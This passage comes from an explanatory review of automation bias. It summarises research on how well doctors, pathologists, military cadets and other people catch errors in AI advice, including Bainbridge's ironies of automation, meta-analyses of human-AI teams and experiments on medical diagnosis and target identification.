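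Some researchers use a measure called relative self-reliance, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. In the invented experiment it is 6 out of 12, or 50%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, counted nine studies that used it and 13 that measured simple over-reliance on incorrect advice. Researchers can calculate relative self-reliance only if people give an answer before they see the advice. An orchestration layer usually shows the advice from the start. An officer who opens a ranked target list has no earlier judgement on record, so the measure is normally impossible to calculate at work.

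### Ironies of automation

The model treats w and d as independent, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to think they are linked. Bainbridge pointed out that designers of automated industrial plants who regard operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators, who now mostly supervise, get less practice at those tasks. When they do have to take over, the plant is probably behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

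Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails.

Bainbridge's most serious irony applies directly to AI advice. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer uses more information and decides faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Where human judgement was already inadequate, she wrote, the person monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task".

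In the model, her argument implies that d falls as w falls. Suppose that when errors become ten times rarer, the reviewer's attention slips and d drops from 60% to 20%. The reviewer then approves 4 of the 5 wrong proposals, compared with 20 under the weaker system. Even a reviewer who caught nothing would approve only 5. So the irony is not an argument against better systems when N is fixed and errors are about equally serious. But it does mean that the reviewer contributes little to the improvement, and that an institution cannot rely on human review to stop the rare mistake that does the most damage.

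Some of this applies less well to people who approve proposals, because a planner who has to accept or reject every transfer is more active than an operator who watches a steady dial. But people can be active without paying attention. Plants used to make operators keep a log so that they would look at the readings, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Planners could come to click "approve" just as automatically.

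Bainbridge also described a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should work by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Buyers of AI decision support usually put efficiency first. Bainbridge drew on experiments and experience from process control and aviation, but she did not estimate the size of these effects.

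### More automation and worse failures

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree rises when the machine does more within a stage of a task or takes over later stages, such as selecting an action as well as analysing information. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

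The 2014 analysis measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after a breakdown. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis used only the order of the conditions. It therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size in errors or minutes. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

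The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six studies of this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them supplied figures for that performance. The correlation is therefore a much weaker reason than it appears to let software sort the evidence but leave the recommendation to people.

A breakdown also differs from wrong advice because the automation stops and the person has to do the job by hand, whereas a system that ranks the wrong building first keeps running and looks normal. Breakdowns therefore mainly test the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The analysis's measure of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing, is more relevant to wrong advice because it counted following such advice as a sign of lost awareness. Awareness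 fell with more automation, but the correlation was only −0.29 and results were inconsistent across studies.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with experienced operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They found no such trade-off and concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve failed to close, but the automation that guided operators through test procedures kept working, and good guidance might well help operators deal with a stuck valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. These are strong objections to the test, but they do not show that the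 effect occurs among experts at work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this remains open.

### When people with AI do worse than the better of the two

The break-even calculation predicts that human review will reduce accuracy when a system is already much better than its reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that allow a rough test of this prediction. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

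On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as in the model.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

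| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people rejected right suggestions more often than they corrected wrong ones, by 4 cases in every 100. In the bird task, 27 of every 100 suggestions were wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90% accuracy, even if they kept every right suggestion. So d, the share of wrong suggestions they corrected, was at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. To judge the value of review, a hospital or headquarters therefore has to know how well its reviewers perform without the system, as well as how accurate the system is.

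The negative average is less certain than often assumed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23. All the results also depend on the tasks and measures researchers chose. Accuracy counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally, but a person reviewing strikes may be right to accept many needless rejections to prevent one unlawful attack.

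In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that participants had little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, and only 10 papers included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were correct. When the AI explained its advice but people didn't learn the outcome, people with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and outcomes, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though too uncertain to rule out zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. If feedback is the cause, supply chain planners have an advantage over military officers, because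 planners soon see whether a warehouse ran out, while an officer may never learn what was inside a building.

Explanations alone do not seem to solve the problems with human review. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that explain their output, found that people did better with these systems than with no AI support, but that the explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

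Most of these experiments used older AI that classified or predicted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find new papers and extract their results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. More capable AI has not removed the problem, possibly because, as in the break-even calculation, a better system leaves fewer mistakes for a reviewer to correct.

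In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The analysis cannot show that the division of labour caused this, but the model offers a possible explanation. Reviewers have little to add if they repeat the system's work with the same evidence and less time, but they bring in new information if they check a separate question, such as whether another region needs the stock.

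Whether people can discuss a question with the AI may also matter. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not ask about it. On every item that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it, so wrong advice lowered d below the level that similar reviewers could achieve unaided. In a second dataset, 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. They improved by 16 percentage points with a weak model and 24 with a stronger one, and gained even on questions that the model could not answer alone.

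The two datasets differ in tasks and participants as well as in the form of the exchange, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. The language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are also much less capable than those of 2026. Still, a ranked worklist or a target nomination resembles the fixed advice much more than the conversation, unless the reviewer can question the system and has time to do so.

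## Experiments with doctors who receive AI advice

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from benign to probably malignant and guides what happens to the patient next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

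| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, an inexperienced radiologist rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one between five and six. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America, gives the group sizes. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, so the figure of 45.5% for that group is based on only 60 ratings.

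The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no readings without a suggestion. The gap of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Even when the suggestion was right, each group chose a different category about a fifth of the time, so the radiologists were not simply copying it.

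Doctors may be as vulnerable to bad advice from people as from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. The researchers gave half the doctors access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they deliberately put errors into the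 recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Raters who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors in the unaltered-advice group averaged 84.9% and those in the flawed-advice group averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages appear to cover all six cases, although both groups had unaltered advice on three of them. If so, the loss on the three flawed cases may have been about twice as large.

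The trial showed that doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of training. It had no group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so the training may still have helped.

### Mistakes that the models made themselves

Researchers who plant errors also decide how convincing those errors are. Other experiments use a working model and record whatever mistakes it makes. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early example, gave complex written cases to 50 physicians, some with access to GPT-4 and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now several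 generations old, and later results have been better, even with the same model. It modestly improved physicians' performance in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 physicians.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer gain in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. For the experiment, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven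 physicians improved and one got worse.

The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The physicians accepted correct advice in 64% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and resisted wrong advice in 65% of the cases where their first answer was right. But because CORA was right far more often than wrong, they lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and only 17 by following bad advice. A physician who always copied CORA would have been right in 87.5% of decisions, about five percentage points above the physicians' actual rate. This fits the break-even calculation.

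The "false reliance" in the title concerns the citations. When physicians started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if they thought at least one passage supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing any evidence that the answer is correct.

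These numbers are small. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those whom the answer had already persuaded may have judged the citations generously. To find out whether the citations themselves mislead, researchers would have to vary them independently of the answer.

In six of the decisions in the table, a physician also changed a right answer that CORA had confirmed. This happened more often in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where doctors assessed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. But in 33 of those 46, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's. People sometimes change a right answer for no visible reason, so a count of these changes overstates the harm from wrong advice unless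 it excludes cases in which the advice was right.

### A copilot during the consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient that ran on GPT-4o. The cases came from a pool of 40 that were deliberately difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a commercial assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses that the doctor could not see, which made it possible to estimate how often doctors reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI by coincidence.

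At the end of each consultation the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 75% of the consultations with the assistant and 65% of those without it. The doctors' first choice was correct in 56% of consultations with the assistant and 51% without it, a difference too uncertain to count as an improvement. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the comparison may overstate the assistant's benefit. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

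The background diagnoses provide the estimate of coincidence.

| Main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when visible | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the suggested mistake in 57% of cases, but doctors who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake in 40%, so the first figure alone would overstate how often the suggestions misled them. The difference after adjustment was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to +37, so it may be due to chance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with breast-imaging residents, classed every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This simpler method also counts mistakes the residents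 would have made without the AI.

The result is more worrying alongside the second row, which shows that seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, hardly more than seeing a wrong one did. Cusacovich and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the numbers are small, but the doctors showed little sign of being able to tell good suggestions from bad.

The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases. It raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. Luck probably exaggerates this contrast, because the researchers graded difficulty by how well doctors without the assistant did in the same experiment. If those doctors happened to do well on a case, it counted as easy and the assistant looked harmful.

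### Pathologists under time pressure

The experiments above gave doctors a reasonable amount of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied how long doctors had to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test requires enough tumour DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

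Twenty-eight experts took part, 25 of them pathologists, and most had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI help and, after a two-week break, in the same images with a prediction from an AI model. The experiment used a real model's predictions, including its mistakes. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, because some came from datasets unlike its training data. In both rounds, the experts assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown.

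The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues then counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. The experts changed sides to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 assessments they made with its help, correcting an error in 29 and overturning a correct judgement in 38. The mean error can fall despite this, because many estimates may move closer to the truth while a few cross the 25% threshold, which matters for treatment.

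The 38 overturned judgements are 7% of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make them more frequent, as 19 occurred in the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in the 280 without it. It did seem to increase the mean error in these judgements, from 19.4 points without the countdown to 27.8 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that people in a hurry lean more heavily on the advice. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction:

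final estimate ≈ constant + *a* × (first estimate) + *b* × (AI prediction)

With the countdown, *a* fell from 0.57 to 0.50 and *b* rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20% and the AI predicts 60%. Leaving out the constant, the final estimate is about 36% without the countdown and 39% with it. Both are on the wrong side of the threshold, but the second is further from the first estimate. Errors can therefore grow larger without becoming more frequent, although a three-point shift would explain only part of the eight-point difference found in the experiment.

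That difference is uncertain. It compares two sets of 19 judgements whose errors varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. Its standard error is about six points, by a rough calculation from their figures, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger, because it comes from nearly all the assessments and the effect was statistically significant.

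No one in the experiment estimated the images twice without AI. Pathologists are known to disagree widely on this task, and one who estimates 23% today might well estimate 27% in two weeks. Some of the 38 overturned judgements and some of the 29 corrections may therefore be ordinary inconsistency that happened to match the AI's prediction. The experiment also put a countdown on every image, whereas pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting.

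### Experience and seniority

The experiments differ on how much experience protects a doctor from wrong advice. Experience reduced the damage in the mammography experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found no damage among the most experienced readers. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without these false alarms, but in only 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

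The difference may come from the task. A reader can look at the marked spot on an artery and recognise a harmless variant, whereas a BI-RADS category is an overall judgement with no single spot to check. But both experiments had very few experienced readers, so the difference may also be due to chance.

Most of the other evidence suggests that experience gives some protection against incorrect AI advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, people with more years in the job moved less towards the AI's prediction, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the field, also reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

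Doctors who resist AI advice lose accuracy when the advice is good. In the study of ear diseases, otology professors who initially disagreed with the AI accepted its diagnosis in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. Doctors of any rank were right 96% of the time when they accepted it, but professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

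*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found something similar with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI supported it, and non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake after correct advice. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, junior radiologists changed 30% of their diagnoses after seeing a language model's answer, and senior radiologists changed 21%. About four-fifths of all changes were improvements, so the juniors' greater willingness to change probably helped them.

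These results suggest that experienced doctors give less weight to AI advice in general and are not necessarily better at spotting which advice is wrong. The aneurysm study is the main exception. Putting a senior doctor in charge of review is therefore most useful when the system is often wrong.

### How the experiments differ from hospital work

Wrong advice was common in all five of the main experiments.

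| Experiment | Origin of the wrong advice | How much of the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Chosen by the researchers | 12 of 40 mammograms (30%) |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | Inserted by the researchers | 3 of 6 cases (50%) in one group |
| Chanda and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | 98 of 260 consultations (38%) |
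| Rosbach and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | Substantial errors on about half the images |

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the error rate in the mammography experiment was far above that of systems in clinical use. Researchers need many errors because, with only one wrong suggestion in 200, they would need thousands of readings to measure anything. Because their error rates are artificially high, none of these experiments can predict how many patients a real system would harm. But they may not exaggerate how readily a doctor follows any particular piece of wrong advice. People who meet a mistake every few cases have reason to stay alert, and Bainbridge's argument about monitoring implies that they would be less alert if mistakes were rare.

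Test sets also often contain a higher share of disease than doctors see in practice. Standard screening finds about five cancers in every 1,000 women, but half the mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) showed cancer. One aim of the study was to find out how such a high share affects radiologists, who may look at images differently if they expect to find cancer.

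The cases were also written, simulated or taken from archives, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Rosbach and colleagues accept that their participants may have been less diligent than at work. But the experiments also removed some of the ways doctors normally catch mistakes. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had agreed not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and the doctors in Madrid could not order scans or laboratory tests. In a real clinic, a doctor may correct a wrong first diagnosis as soon as the blood results arrive. It is therefore unclear whether these artificial conditions make doctors look better or worse than they are.

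Chanda and colleagues' physicians also never learned whether a recommendation had been right. Doctors at work sometimes do, and might become better at judging a system over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a simple version of this with an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as either very or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians gave the treatment and saw enough results to show that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Feedback may help, as Berger and colleagues' analysis suggested, but doctors may discount it when it contradicts the AI's advice.

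The largest gap concerns errors of omission. All five experiments in the table gave the doctor an answer and recorded what happened when it was wrong, so they mostly measured errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an exception, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share they detected was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but its result is relevant to triage tools because they leave most scans unflagged.

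## Experiments on identifying military targets

Researchers can test radiologists on archived scans whose diagnosis is known. Armed forces rarely release comparable records of targets, so experiments on targeting mostly use invented tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones.

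1. Participants learned which features of an aircraft, such as the shape of its tail, marked it as friendly or hostile. In five practice rounds they saw clear pictures, had no time limit and found out whether they were right.
2. Ten test rounds followed, with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the features was completely hidden.
3. After answering, participants usually received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.
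4. They then kept or changed their answer.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, apparently with equal chances. The advice therefore carried no information, although participants could not know this.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, regardless of the person's accuracy, so participants switched in at most 46% of disagreements. Studies that count only disagreements therefore find larger effects. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians and report that participants reversed their identifications when a robot randomly disagreed with them.

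Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined quiz answers, familiarity with the subject and experience with programming and AI products into a score from 0 to 1. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice in an estimated 20% of rounds. The rate peaked at 25% near the average score, which was only 0.23, and fell to 16% among people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

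The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate is not necessarily over-reliance. In a separate analysis, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased. This supports the idea that knowledgeable people use advice better. But three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the results for high scores depend on few people, who may also differ in other ways.

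### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It seemed reasonable to predict either that officers who expect to fight at high speed would defer to machines more than civilians do, or that their training would make them more careful.

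To measure mistakes, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
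| Adjusted estimate of following wrong advice, wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice the raw rates because their denominators differ. The raw rates appear to divide by all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 reported. If the advice was wrong in half of the 516, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 rounds, or 7.8%. The same calculation gives 18.0% for the public. Adjusting for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI therefore changed little. The difference between the groups is also unlikely to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for the public.

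The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in half the rounds, cadets failed to switch in 229 of 258 such rounds, or 89%, and the public in 90%. Most of them had probably already given the correct answer and kept it, since it is hard to believe that people rejected nine out of ten correct suggestions. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but that would leave about half as many rounds as it reports.

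Kahn and colleagues call these cases algorithm aversion, but they accept that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system. A cadet who is right 77% of the time and rejects an adviser that is right half the time is also not showing aversion in the usual sense.

Despite the nearly equal rates, cadets may have been better than the public at correcting wrong first answers when the advice was right. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the rounds with right advice and corrected it in 29, or half. The public would have corrected 78 of about 382, or a fifth. These shares are only illustrative, because the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds.

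### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they cannot prove it. All cadets study military decision-making and the basics of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public sample made almost no distinction. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, even though those advisers were no more accurate than the others.

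However, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for participants' group. If the cadets did better because they had been taught about AI, the better-informed participants within each group should have done better too. Training in decision-making could still have helped in some other way, but the experiment included no untrained cadets for comparison. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may already have been more careful when they arrived.

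Another problem is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously true of the decision to trust an algorithm. They acknowledge that the three-year gap explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The groups also differed in nationality, and 57% of the public sample were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

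Ability and attention may matter more than any of these. Members of the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, even with clear pictures and unlimited time. Some may not have understood the task or may have clicked without looking. A person who chose both answers at random would change from right to wrong in a quarter of the rounds with wrong advice, which would look like serious automation bias even if they never read the advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice results, but five rounds are a crude measure, since someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

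The cadets were also about as likely to change their answer for a human analyst as for an AI. They may therefore be less easily swayed by any advice, which is useful in a reviewer but is little evidence about automation in particular. A convincing test of training would assign it at random. We can't assume that training would work, because in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, wrong advice misled many of them even after 20 hours of instruction.

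The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system did not prompt them. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no opportunity to make this kind of error.

### From one aircraft to a nominated target

The aircraft task fairly closely resembles one part of air defence, where an operator has seconds to decide whether a single object is friendly. It is much less like approving a building for an air strike. In the easier rounds, anyone can find the answer by comparing the wings and tail in the picture with the guide. A photograph of a building rarely shows who uses it, so an officer has to rely on intercepted signals, reports and earlier analysis, which the same system may have selected. The officer then has to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

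In the harder rounds, participants could not fully check the advice, so Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their count of mistakes. These rounds are closer to real targeting, where advice is often difficult to verify. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answer about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that advice has more influence when it is hard to check.

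Participants also gave an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them more likely to defend it, whereas an officer usually sees the nomination first. But an officer planning a strike normally has more than ten seconds, can ask for further intelligence and knows that people may die. The aircraft task does not show the combined effect of these differences, so neither 3.9% nor 8.3% is an estimate of how often officers approve wrong targets.

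### Decisions to strike or shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, imitated the approval of strikes more closely, using a detailed replica of a decision-support system for targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

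This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine over a person. It is weaker evidence that they review the machine's proposals well, because the comparison concerns their willingness to approve strikes. People can be warier of software than of colleagues and still approve too many strikes proposed by either. Also, preferring human officers is a mistake only if the system's information deserved as much trust as theirs.

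More detailed information removed the gap. According to the abstract, features that explain the system's recommendations encourage "more thoughtful evaluations". But extra detail can also make a mistake more convincing, as CORA's citations may have done for some doctors. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to check whether the detail raised approval of sound proposals more than approval of unsound ones. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study. Participants in an experiment also know that no one will be killed, and may take more care because researchers are watching. Evidence of what officers do under the pressure of a real campaign comes instead from testimony and official records.

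*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 trainee officers in Australia decided whether to shoot. Each played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera. The orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those that computer-vision software adds, and some of the labels were wrong.

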